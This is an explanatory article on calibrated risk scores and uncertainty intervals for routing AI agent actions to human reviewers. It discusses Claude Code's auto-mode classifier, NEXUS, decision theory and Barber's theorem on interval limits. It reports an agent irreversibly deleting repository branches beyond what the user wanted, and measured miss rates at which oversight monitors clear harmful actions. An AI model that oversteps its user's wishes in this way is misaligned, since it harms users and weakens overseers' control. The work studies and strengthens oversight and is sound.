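# Calibrated uncertainty intervals for AI risk scores and their use in routing cases to human review

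## How a risk score sends a case to a human reviewer

Companies increasingly use AI systems as agents, which run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages on a person's behalf. Nobody can check every action by hand, so developers use an automated scorer to give each action a risk score before the agent takes it. The score estimates how likely harm is or how severe it would be. A routing rule then uses the score to clear or block the action automatically, or to send it to a human reviewer. The same arrangement works for other AI outputs, such as chatbot answers.

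A risk score is an estimate that may rest on thousands of past cases or only a handful. A point estimate, which gives a single best value, doesn't show which. An uncertainty interval adds a range around the estimate that is wider when there is less evidence. Whether a routing rule needs that range depends on how the rule works.

### From a proposed action to a decision

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps a log of incidents in which its agents went further than the user wanted. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked a set by name and issued a command to delete them.

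Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, now checks such a command. Tools on a fixed list that cannot change anything, such as file search, run immediately, and so do edits inside the user's own project. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that stands in for a human approver. Its first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. A second stage reasons at length about whatever the first stage flagged. The classifier blocks the branch deletion because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. Claude Code then passes the refusal back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over the approvals. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans since August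 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That path uses no numeric score, but it still has a line between "allow" and "block", and moving that line trades blocked benign actions against missed harmful ones. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, Anthropic found that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the benign calls, while the full pipeline blocked only 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had overstepped the user's wishes, the miss rate (the share of harmful cases that the system clears without review) rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with the full pipeline. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) measures the same trade-off with an explicit threshold. It tests a range of cut-offs on 125 hand-labelled agent actions and records, for each one, the share of dangerous actions that pass and the share of safe actions sent to a person unnecessarily.

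A numeric score lets an operator see and adjust the thresholds for each decision. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a specification for admitting or refusing agent actions, scores each request from 0 to 100. The score starts at a base value and increases with points for the resource, the context, the agent's recent history and unusual patterns of requests. A recent denial, for example, adds 20 points. At the standard level of autonomy, the protocol approves requests that score up to 39, escalates those from 40 to 69 and denies those at 70 or above. The calculation uses no machine learning and always gives the same score for the same input, so an auditor can reconstruct each decision.

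Choosing the inputs to a risk score is partly a matter of judgement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends weighing the kind of action (reading is safer than deleting), the sensitivity of the resource, any influence from untrusted text, the chain of delegation behind the request, and departures from the agent's usual behaviour. It also says that a score must not replace fixed rules. If a policy forbids sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval, a low score does not justify sending it. The score should apply only to actions that the rules permit, where it can trigger an extra approval or closer logging.

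### Calibrated scores

The *Agent Control Protocol* scores a request by adding up points, so a score of 40 is a point total and does not mean that 40% of such requests turn out harmful. An operator can use these scores to rank requests, but not to compare the risk with the cost of a reviewer's time.

A calibrated score allows the comparison because it matches observed frequency, so about 10% of the cases scored 0.10 prove harmful. If S is the score and Y = 1 means a harmful outcome, calibration requires P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every value s the scorer outputs.

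Raw scores often fail this requirement, and developers correct them afterwards with a calibration set, labelled cases that they kept out of training. One widely known correction is Platt scaling, which passes the raw score s through an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b)),

and chooses a and b so that the resulting probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. This is logistic regression with a single input. It is easy to implement, but as the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out, the curve can take only that one shape. Where the true relation has a different shape, the correction can do damage, and in one of the survey's examples, with a small neural network, Platt scaling made calibration worse over several ranges of the score.

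Even after a perfect correction, a score can be too high or too low for a particular case, because calibration concerns only the average over all cases with the same score. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. They call the resulting error grouping loss, and they found it in standard pre-trained vision and language models, notably when the data differed from the training data.

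### NEXUS, a system that routes on a calibrated score

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that intercepts an agent's plan before any step runs. The plan is an ordered list of tool calls with their arguments, permissions and side effects. The monitor uses nine fixed rules and a scan of the arguments to check for violations, and grades each one as low, medium, high or critical.

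A logistic-regression scorer runs alongside the rules. Its nine inputs are the length of the plan, the numbers of file, database and network steps, the total estimated cost, the variety of tool types, and whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something. Platt scaling turns the scorer's output into a risk score between 0 and 1.

NEXUS blocks any plan with two or more critical violations, whatever its risk score. If a plan has exactly one, NEXUS blocks it without human review at a score of 0.75 or more, and otherwise asks the user, who serves as the human reviewer, to confirm it. Plans with high-severity violations also go to the user, while those with medium-severity violations go back for revision. If none of these rules applies, a plan scoring 0.70 or more still goes to the user, and one with a lower score proceeds.

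The evidence comes from a benchmark of 428 synthetic plans, 420 of them generated from templates. Hossain and colleagues used 240 plans to fit the scorer, 60 to calibrate it, and 128 to test it. (They also describe a 63-plan validation set for choosing thresholds, though the other three sets already account for all 428 plans.) On the test plans, the rules alone chose the correct one of the four responses 36.7% of the time, and the rules with the score did so 64.1% of the time. The entire gain came from 35 plans that moved from "ask the user" to "block", the correct response for all 35. The score did not improve detection, since the monitor let through 6 of the 103 unsafe plans with or without it.

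Calibration improved too. The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between score and observed frequency across score bands, fell from 0.085 to 0.013 with Platt scaling. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, reached 0.012 in the paper's results, although the text describes Platt scaling as having the lowest error of the methods tried. The difference of 0.001 is too small to matter with 128 plans spread over 15 bands, an average of fewer than nine per band.

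Hossain and colleagues report intervals for their summary results, such as a 95% interval of 56% to 72% for the accuracy of 64.1%, but not for the scores of individual plans. A plan that scores 0.74 can go to the user while one that scores 0.76 is blocked, and an operator can't tell from the output whether a curve fitted to 60 plans can distinguish between the two.

### Two classes of action with the same score

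Suppose that an overseer has labelled 400 past actions in class A, and 40 proved harmful. Class B is an unusual kind of action, so the overseer has only ten labelled examples, of which one proved harmful. The point estimate is 0.10 for both classes. Suppose also that the review threshold is 0.20, set by weighing the effort of a review against the damage from a missed harm. A point rule sends a case to review when its point estimate reaches the threshold, so it clears new actions from both classes without review.

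Across the two classes, 41 of 410 actions were harmful, exactly 10%, so a scorer that gives every action 0.10 is perfectly calibrated on these data by the definition above. But the overseer knows the harm rate of class A fairly well and very little about that of class B.

An interval expresses the difference. The usual textbook formula takes the observed share p of n cases and adds and subtracts 1.96·√(p(1−p)/n) for a 95% interval. In class B that gives a range from −0.09 to 0.29, and a harm rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

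[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

When n is large, the terms in z² are negligible and the result is close to the textbook one. When n is small, they pull the range towards 0.5 and keep it between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that the labelled actions in a class are independent draws with the same harm rate.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled actions | 400 | 10 |
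| Harmful | 40 | 1 |
| Point estimate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 95% Wilson interval | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Width | 0.06 | 0.39 |

An interval's width is its upper end minus its lower end. Coverage is the share of intervals, over many uses of a method, that contain the true harm rate of the class, so it describes the method rather than any single interval. The intervals are calibrated when their coverage matches the stated level.

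Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage by simulation. They drew true success rates at random, generated small datasets from each and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 data points, textbook intervals labelled 95% contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level even in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson intervals for yes-or-no data, after comparing methods on both coverage and width. Both measures are necessary because an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true rate but gives no information about it.

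A method can therefore have calibrated scores without calibrated intervals, as the pooled scorer does. It can also have intervals that contain the true rate 95% of the time while its point estimates are consistently too high.

A simplified case shows the approximate size of the problem in NEXUS. If all 60 of its calibration plans had received the same raw score and 45 of them (75%) had been unsafe, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate would run from 0.63 to 0.84, which includes both thresholds. The real curve uses plans with many different scores, so this is only a rough guide, but it gives little reason to trust the second decimal place.

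The overseer faces two kinds of uncertainty about class B. Aleatoric uncertainty is doubt about whether the next action will prove harmful, which would remain even if the overseer knew the class's true harm rate. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the rate itself, and it comes from limited data, the choice of model or a change of setting. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat. The Wilson interval measures the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from having few labels, which is why it is so much wider for class B.

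*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that the boundary between these two kinds of uncertainty depends on what information the scorer has. In Claude Code, for example, the command "git reset --hard" discards uncommitted work if there is any and does no harm otherwise. If the scorer receives only the command, the outcome appears random. Anthropic now also gives its classifier the state of the repository, which removes much of that apparent randomness.

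*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined solely as the part that more data will remove, as textbooks often define it. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, but the model must predict labels in a second region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. Only an example from the second region can reveal the bit, and one is enough. Class B has a milder version of this problem. Another thousand labels from class A would not change its interval, and a rule that clears every class B action without review will not produce new class B labels.

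Classes A and B have the same best single estimate of risk, 0.10. For class A, the whole interval lies below the review threshold of 0.20, so clearing its actions looks safe at any value in the interval. For class B, the threshold falls near the middle of the interval and the upper end is 0.40, so the single estimate is not enough to decide whether the next action should go to a human reviewer.

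## When a single risk number is enough for routing and when it is not

If the overseer can assign a loss to each review and each missed harm, and wants only to minimize average loss, the mean risk is enough to decide whether to send an action to a reviewer. A wide interval around the risk score is then not in itself a reason for review. Class B, which has ten labels and an interval from 0.02 to 0.40, should be treated the same as any other class with the same mean. This argument is hard to fault if its assumptions hold, so the useful question is which of them fail in practice.

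### The cost model behind the 0.20 threshold

Suppose that a review counts as a loss of 20 units, mostly the reviewer's time, that a missed harm counts as a loss of 100, and that the reviewer catches every harm. Reviewing an action then means a loss of 20 whatever its risk, while clearing an action with risk r means an average loss of 100·r. Review gives the smaller average loss when 100·r is more than 20, so the threshold is 0.20.

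If the overseer is unsure about r, the expected loss from clearing the action is

E[100·r] = 100·E[r].

The expected loss from clearing an action rises linearly with its risk, so possible overestimates and underestimates cancel and only the mean risk affects it. The expected loss is 10 whether the risk is known to be 0.10 or is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.20.

Medical statisticians use the same model to decide who should get a test or a treatment. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2021) explains how a treatment threshold implies a ratio between the benefit of a correct treatment and the harm of a needless one. If doctors give heart-attack patients a more aggressive treatment whenever the risk of death within 30 days exceeds 2%, they imply that the benefit is 98/2 = 49 times the harm. For the 0.20 threshold,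 the ratio is 4, because a review that catches a harm saves 100 − 20 = 80 and a needless review wastes 20.

Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues argue in *Decision curve analysis* (2023) that anyone forced to decide should take the option with the highest expected utility, however uncertain the estimates. They imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses to the station. Based on past journeys, the estimated chance of arriving on time is 70% with one bus and 67% with the other, a difference that is far from statistically significant (p = 0.6). The statistician should still take the first bus, because the only alternative is to flip a coin. A router is in much the same position, since it cannot delay an action until more data arrive.

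Insisting on certainty can also harm patients. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of 600 men in which a cancer model spares 9 in every 100 men a biopsy at a threshold of 10%. At a threshold of 7.5%, the study would need about 12,000 men for a reasonable chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. Doctors who waited for that evidence would carry out many needless biopsies.

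### A score that is not the mean risk

The cost model requires the mean risk, E[r], but most scorers output a plug-in value, which can differ from the mean. A plug-in value is the risk calculated from a model fitted to past cases, as though the fitted parameters were exact.

Class B, for example, has a plug-in value of 1/10, or 0.10. If the overseer treats every harm rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before seeing any labels, the mean after h harmful cases out of n is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 0.167 for class B and 0.102 for class A. The expected loss from clearing a class B action is therefore 16.7, not 10. Using the mean instead of the plug-in value doesn't change the decision at a threshold of 0.20, but it would reverse it at 0.15. The mean also depends on the starting assumption, because ten labels are too few to outweigh it.

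Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a case in which accounting for uncertainty reverses the decision. A patient wants a biopsy if the risk of prostate cancer is at least 0.05. A logistic-regression model estimates the risk at 0.051, which favours the biopsy. Riley and colleagues then refitted the model on many resampled versions of the data (the bootstrap) to get a distribution of risks for the same patient. Its mean was 0.047 and its median 0.043, both below the threshold, so the better decision was no biopsy.

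The difference arises because a logistic model adds up its evidence as log-odds and converts the total to a probability through an S-shaped curve. Suppose an action's log-odds are equally likely to be −2.5 or −0.5. The plug-in value uses the midpoint, −1.5, which converts to a risk of 0.18, so the point rule clears the action. But the two possible risks are 0.08 and 0.38, which average 0.23. Clearing the action therefore has an expected loss of about 23, compared with 20 for reviewing it.

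The mean is higher than the plug-in value in this example but lower in the biopsy case. At low risks the curve alone raises the mean, so the refitted models must have given the biopsy patient lower log-odds, on average, than the original fit did. Because the difference can go either way, an overseer can't correct plug-in scores by adding a standard margin.

The stakes in each case are usually small. Riley and colleagues expect reversals mainly when the estimate is close to the threshold and the distribution is heavily skewed. Near the threshold, the two options have almost the same expected loss, and in the log-odds example the wrong choice adds less than 3 units. The scorer can prevent these reversals by outputting the mean, which is still a single number, and the width of the distribution then no longer affects the decision.

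### Errors that many actions share

A point rule treats each action separately, but an overseer is responsible for all of them together. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a known risk of 2%. About 20 will be harmful, and the total will rarely be below 11 or above 29.

Now suppose the overseer doesn't know how well the scorer works in this agent's setting. There is an 80% chance that every action has a risk of 0.5% and a 20% chance that every action has a risk of 8%. The mean is still 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%. But over 1,000 actions, the overseer will now see about 5 harms or about 80, and almost never 20.

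At 100 units per harm, the expected loss is 2,000 in both situations. The difference between them matters when losses grow faster than the number of harms. Suppose a response team can repair up to 40 harms at 100 units each, and each further harm causes a loss of 1,000. With a known 2% risk, the expected loss is still about 2,000. With the shared error, it is 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × (4,000 + 40,000) = 9,200.

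Reviewing a small random sample of the actions would help the overseer tell which case applies. Fifty reviews would cost 1,000 units, and the chance of finding two or more harmful actions is about 3% in the safe case and 92% in the dangerous one. If the risk is 8%, clearing each action that could add to an overwhelmed team's work costs 80 units on average, four times the cost of a review.

Intervals around the individual scores would not show this problem. If each action independently had an 80% chance of carrying a 0.5% risk and a 20% chance of carrying an 8% risk, every score would have the same interval as before, yet the total would again be close to 20. The overseer also needs to know whether the errors are correlated, which is plausible when many copies of one agent work in the same unfamiliar setting and one scorer rates them all.

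### A limit on the miss rate

The routing rule with the lowest expected loss can miss a large share of the harm. Suppose 900 routine actions each have a risk of 0.05 and 100 unusual ones each have a risk of 0.55. The expected number of harms is 45 + 55 = 100. A point rule with a threshold of 0.20 reviews only the unusual actions, so it misses 45 of the 100 expected harms, or 45%. Given the assumed losses per review and per missed harm, this is the right choice, with a total expected loss of 6,500.

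An organisation may still have promised a regulator or its customers a miss rate of at most 10%. It can then clear only 200 of the routine actions, which leaves 10 missed harms, and must review the other 800. The total loss rises to 17,000, so the limit has the same effect as assigning a much larger loss to each missed harm.

A point estimate is still enough if the risks are known. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a closely related problem, in which an agent can ask a person or a tool for support. They minimise the number of requests while capping the share of cases in which support would have helped but the agent acted alone. They prove that the best policy is to ask for support whenever the probability that it will help exceeds a cut-off. A stricter cap only lowers the cut-off.

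Uncertainty matters when the overseer has to show that the miss rate stays within the 10% limit. Suppose all 900 routine actions share the same risk, which is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.08, so the mean is still 0.05. Clearing 200 of them then misses about 4 harms out of 73, or 16 out of 127, which is 13%. The policy therefore has an even chance of breaking the limit, although the mean risk has not changed. To stay within the limit in both cases, the overseer can clear no more than 158 actions, a number calculated from the higher risk of 0.08. Methods that guarantee a miss rate make a similar allowance using real labels.

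### What a review teaches

Vickers and colleagues do use uncertainty to show where more research is worthwhile. After catching the train, their statistician might collect more bus times for the next trip, so the decision and the research are separate. In routing they overlap, because a review both protects against the present harm and produces a label, while a cleared action often produces no label. Kiyani and colleagues face the same difficulty, since their system gets feedback on whether support would have helped only when the agent asks for it. Their algorithm therefore also requests support in a small random share of the cases below the cut-off.

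In decision theory, the expected value of perfect information is the average gain from knowing the true risk before deciding, compared with deciding on present knowledge. Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculated it for a model that predicts death after a heart attack, using 1,000 patients and the 2% threshold. The fitted model added 0.0006 to the net benefit, which is the number of correct treatments per patient minus the weighted harm of needless ones. The correct model would have added 0.0011. Knowing the true risks would therefore have added about 5 correct treatments per 10,000 patients beyond the fitted model, nearly as many as the fitted model itself added.

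The same calculation gives different results for class A and class B. Under the assumption that gave class B a mean of 0.167, its true harm rate has a 32% chance of exceeding 0.20. If the overseer knew the true rate, they would review class B actions if it exceeded 0.20 and clear them otherwise, which would save an average of 2.9 units per action. Knowing the rate for class A would save practically nothing, because that rate is almost certainly below the threshold.

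Reviewing 20 class B actions would give partial information about their risk. The expected loss is 20 units for reviewing an action and 16.7 for clearing it, so the 20 reviews add 67 units of loss. There is a 28% chance that they find five or more harmful actions, which would raise the mean above 0.20 and switch the rule to review. Averaged over all possible results, the new labels save 2.1 units on each later class B action. This saving exceeds the initial 67 units after little more than 30 such actions and reaches about 2,000 units after 1,000. A point rule would never trigger these reviews, because 0.167 is below 0.20.

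This calculation relied on knowing that class B has ten labels, but a model with many inputs has no such count. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, propose a substitute. They ask how many cases with identical inputs would give an observed rate as precise as the model's prediction. If p is the predicted risk and Var(p) is the variance of that prediction, the answer is

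n = p(1 − p) / Var(p).

In a sample of 1,214 heart-attack patients, only 28 arrived in shock, and a logistic model's predictions for those 28 had effective sample sizes of 22 to 56. A doctor who mentioned only the full sample of 1,214 would greatly overstate the evidence behind those predictions.

Effective sample size has a weakness that matters for oversight. In a logistic model, it grows without limit as the predicted risk approaches 0 or 1, even for a case far outside the training data. An unusual action with a very low score could therefore appear to have strong evidence behind it. Thomassen and colleagues point out that the measure assumes the model is correct, which is least certain for such an action.

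### The dispute over individual uncertainty

A defender of the single number can answer all four problems in the same way. Given a full distribution for the risks and a stated loss function, the overseer can calculate a single number for each option, its expected loss, and choose the option with the lowest. The mean replaces the plug-in value, the loss function accounts for an overwhelmed response team, a miss-rate limit becomes a constraint, and the value of a label is subtracted from the loss assigned to a review.

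This is correct, but the overseer still needs the distribution to calculate those numbers, and for shared errors it needs a joint distribution over many actions. The answer is also an argument against naive uses of intervals. A rule that reviews class B because the upper end of its interval is 0.40 uses 20 units on review to avoid an expected loss of 16.7. This wastes 3.3 units per action unless the labels have value, or a limit or a steeper loss applies.

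A second defence depends on the decision-maker's goal. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, found that ovarian-cancer models with good overall performance often disagreed about the same patient, but they argue that a model's usefulness across a population is enough to justify decisions based on it. Two models can be equally useful even when only one recommends treating a particular patient. This is a good argument for an overseer who is responsible for total losses, because one unstable score among thousands hardly affects the total.

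Barreñada and colleagues' argument applies less well to automated routing than it first appears. They also hold that medical AI should inform decisions, not dictate them, and they rely on a clinician to discuss the uncertainty with the patient. But when a router clears an action, no person reviews that action. Usefulness across a population also has to be measured in the population where the model will be used, and the overseer in the shared-error example has not yet done that.

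Other opponents object to showing the uncertainty at all. Riley and colleagues cite Michael Kattan, a developer of cancer prediction models, as one of them. A patient with a 0.3 risk of dying within five years already faces uncertainty, because nobody can tell whether that patient will be among the 30 in 100 who die or the 70 who live. On this view, adding a range around the 0.3 is often a needless complication. Thomassen and colleagues cite studies suggesting that confidence intervals barely change how patients perceive their risk, and work by Kattan and others suggesting that they increase worry.

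These are reasons for caution about what people see, but they give little reason to avoid using a distribution inside a routing rule, where software does the arithmetic. Riley and colleagues accept much of the objection. They want every clinical model to quantify the uncertainty of its predictions, but they do not recommend showing that uncertainty to every patient. One of their reasons for quantifying it is fairness. A model can be precise for most patients but very imprecise for groups that were rare in its training data, much as the overseer's estimate is for class B.

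### The risk of harm and the benefit of a review

The cost model also assumed that the reviewer catches every harm. If a review prevents harm with probability q, it saves 100·r·q on average and is worthwhile only when r is more than 0.20/q. Take two actions that both have a known risk of 0.50. In the first, the reviewer can understand the command and would prevent 90% of the harm, so a review saves 45 and costs 20. In the second, the danger lies in code that the reviewer has no time to read. A review would prevent only 30% of the harm, saving 15 at the same cost of 20. Blocking the second action might be better than either clearing or reviewing it. Uncertainty intervals would not distinguish the two actions, because both risks are known exactly and the intervals would have zero width.

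*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), on the automated detection of an irregular heartbeat, argues that a confidence score does not show whether acting on a prediction would do any good. It recommends reporting the expected cost of the decision. But the same prediction can have different costs in different clinics, so a cost reported without the decision model used to calculate it would look more objective than it is.

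Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters for AI agents. The usual approach estimates the probability that an agent will fail and intervenes when that probability is high. They argue that the decision should depend on the advantage of intervening,

τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h),

where h is everything the agent has done so far and Q is the expected utility of each option after costs. The probability of failure describes only what happens if the agent continues.

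Ordinary logs aren't enough to determine τ, because they record only the chosen option. Zhang and colleagues therefore used environments they could replay. They returned an agent to the same point in a task several times and tried each option: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. Most of their results come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with two small language models as the agents. They scored each routing rule by its regret, the average gap between the utility of the option it chose and that of the best option at that point.

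Routing on the failure score had a regret of 0.506, even though the score was fairly well calibrated (calibration error 0.06). Zhang and colleagues then changed only the model's prediction target, keeping the inputs, model type and routing method the same. Regret was 0.513 when the model predicted failure and fell to 0.094 when it predicted the utility of intervening.

This happened because cases with similarly high scores needed different actions. Where the estimated probability of failure was above 0.7, the best option was to intervene in 46% of cases and to quit in 48%, with both kinds of case mixed throughout that range. Better calibration could not separate them. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of a related confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret unchanged, because it kept the scores in the same order and so allowed exactly the same threshold rules. Accounting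 for uncertainty also helped little, as a more flexible controller that used the failure score with a lower confidence bound still had a regret of 0.449.

Those experiments used a near-ideal expert. In a further test on 300 new tasks, the intervention was a handoff to a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Routing on the failure score handed off 48% of the tasks and succeeded on 37%. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed off 35% and succeeded on 45%. Handing off every task succeeded on 40%, which was still below the controller's result.

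The size of the gain depends on the setting. On two benchmarks of reasoning questions, where the intervention was to have the model check its own answer, regret fell by only 0.03 and 0.02, and the second drop could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the check was too weak to help on one benchmark, and that on the other the failure score already contained most of the information the router needed. Their online test also doesn't separate the gain from better handoffs from the gain from quitting hopeless tasks sooner. Failure in these experiments means an unfinished task, not a harmful action. To apply the method to harm, an overseer would need a safe copy of the environment in which to let the harmful actions run.

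## What the interval is supposed to contain

The intervals for classes A and B were ranges for each class's harm rate. Other methods also produce "90%" intervals, but for different quantities, so an overseer who wants to use an interval to route cases has to know which quantity it is meant to contain.

When the agent is about to delete branches on a remote server, the overseer may want to predict the outcome, Y, which is 1 if the deletion does harm and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction set suits this target because it lists the outcomes that are still plausible. The overseer may instead want the probability that the action does harm, π(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where x is everything the scorer has recorded about the action. That calls for a confidence interval, such as 0.05 to 0.15. If the target is a graded quantity, such as the severity from 1 to 5 that a human reviewer would assign, a prediction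 interval such as 2 to 4 makes sense.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, define the first two formally. At the 90% level, a prediction set S and a confidence interval C have to satisfy

P(Y ∈ S(X)) ≥ 0.90 and P(π(X) ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.90.

An overseer can check the coverage of S by counting how often it contains the known outcomes of labelled actions. The overseer can't check the coverage of C this way, because nobody observes π(X).

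### Predicting harm or no harm

For a yes/no harm, the useful prediction sets are {0} and {1}. The set {0, 1} is always right and tells the overseer nothing.

Suppose every action has the same known risk r, somewhere between 0.10 and 0.50. The set {0} is right for a share 1 − r of the actions, which is below 90%. To reach 90%, a method has to output {0, 1} for a share of at least 1 − 0.10/r. That is half the actions at a risk of 0.20, and 80% at a risk of 0.50. Because the actions all carry the same risk, the choice of which ones get {0, 1} is arbitrary.

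The informative sets are also less reliable than their stated coverage suggests. At a risk of 0.20, half of the actions get {0, 1}, which always covers the outcome, and the other half get {0}, which covers it only 80% of the time. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) points out that this gap is unavoidable, because only informative sets can miss the outcome.

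When the risk is 0.10, assigning the set {0} to every action gives exactly 90% coverage, but a router that cleared every action with that set would miss all of the harm.

Prediction sets also mix the two kinds of uncertainty. If the overseer knows that an action's risk is exactly 0.50, a confidence interval for the risk has zero width, but the prediction set will usually be {0, 1}. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, concludes that covering the outcome is not a meaningful goal when labels are this noisy. Covering the outcome works better as a goal when most risks are close to 0 or 1, because a set containing only the likelier outcome is then nearly always right.

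One remedy is to replace the set with a number. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) notes that set size is a poor guide to subtle differences in confidence when there are few classes, and also records the coverage level at which a case's set grows from one label to two. An overseer could rank actions by that level, but it is again a single score with no range around it. Quantiles don't help either, because every quantile of a yes/no outcome is 0 or 1.

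### Predicting a severity rating

A five-point rating scale has values between its extremes, so an interval can exclude some ratings and still be reliable. Researchers have tested this on language models that judge text. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares nine ways of putting an interval around a single model's rating. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, builds intervals for three models, merges them by taking a weighted average of their endpoints, and then widens the result by a margin computed from held-out human ratings.

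The raw intervals are continuous, so Liu converts them to whole ratings. An interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3, and Liu suggests widening it to include 2 and 4 where missing the true rating would have serious consequences. With a 90% coverage target, two methods produced intervals that contained the true rating about 90% of the time in nearly all tests, but these were the widest intervals. Some methods with narrower intervals often fell below 85%.

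These experiments show that the technique works for ratings of the quality of summaries and written reasoning, but they don't show how well it would work for harm. For the summaries, the target was the average of three people's ratings. A single reviewer's rating varies more than an average, so it would probably fall inside an interval built for the average less often.

### Barber's theorem on the probability of harm

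Most overseers would prefer an interval for π(x), the probability that this particular action does harm. Barber proved that no method can provide a narrow interval with guaranteed coverage without assumptions about how risk varies between actions. The proof compares two hypothetical worlds.

In the first world, every action has a 10% risk of harm, and chance decides each time whether harm follows. In the second world, actions come only from a fixed list of a billion different actions taken from the first. A lottery held in advance marked each one as harmful with probability 10%, and the marks never change. About a tenth of the actions on the list are therefore certain to do harm and the others are certain not to, so each action's true probability of harm is 1 or 0, the same as its outcome.

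An overseer labels 1,000 actions and then sees a new one. In the second world, the chance that some action comes up twice is at most 1,000² divided by a billion, or 0.1%. Without a repeat, the overseer can't tell that an action always has the same outcome, and the labels look like independent draws with a 10% probability in both worlds. Any method will therefore produce essentially the same intervals in both.

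A guarantee for every possible distribution must also hold in the second world. Each true probability there is 0 or 1, the same as the outcome, so at least 90% of the intervals must contain the outcome. Since the data look the same in both worlds, at least 90% must also contain the outcome in the first world, apart from the 0.1%, which a longer list makes as small as desired. An interval that covers the probability for every distribution must therefore cover the yes/no outcome as well. A range of 0.07 to 0.13 contains neither 0 nor 1, so it would fail for every action in the second world.

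The same argument sets a minimum for the average width. The hidden risks in the second world don't have to be 0 or 1. They can take any values that average out to the risk t in the first world. Let f(s) be the chance that the interval contains the value s. The average width L is then the integral of f(s) from 0 to 1. For t between 0.10 and 0.50, suppose that a share 1 − 2t of the actions have no risk and that the risks of the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average is still t, and 90% coverage requires

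(1 − 2t)·f(0) + 2t·L ≥ 0.90.

Since f(0) cannot exceed 1, this gives L ≥ 1 − 0.10/(2t). For risks below 0.10, a similar construction gives L ≥ t/0.20.

| Risk shared by every action | Minimum average width at 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 |

The number of labels does not appear in either formula, so more data cannot lower the minimum. Barber also constructed intervals that approach this minimum, but they would be useless for routing. When every risk is 0.10, the interval starts at 0 and ends at a random point between 0 and 1. If an overseer reviewed every action whose interval reached the 0.20 threshold, they would review 80% of the actions, selected at random. When every risk is 0.50, the interval runs from 0 to 1 for 90% of the actions and is empty for the rest.

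### The assumptions that make narrow intervals possible

The theorem applies when the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no exact case has a positive probability of occurring again. It rules out narrow intervals even when they only need 90% coverage on average over new cases. This is a stronger result than ruling them out when 90% coverage is required for each case, because average coverage is easier to achieve.

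Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out what happens when cases do recur. Let M be the number of distinct cases that account for most of what occurs, and n the number of labels. If M is much larger than n², the intervals cannot shrink. If it is much smaller, the best possible width is proportional to

M^(1/4) / n^(1/2),

so four times as many labels halve the width.

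The n² comes from the number of pairs among n labels. With 1,000 labels and 10,000 equally common cases, most cases never appear in the data, but about 50 pairs of labels belong to the same case. Lee and Barber use such repeats to estimate how far a model's predictions are from the true risks on average, and add a margin based on that error to every prediction. Knowing how often each case occurs doesn't lower the bound, so an overseer can't replace labels with a large log of unlabelled actions.

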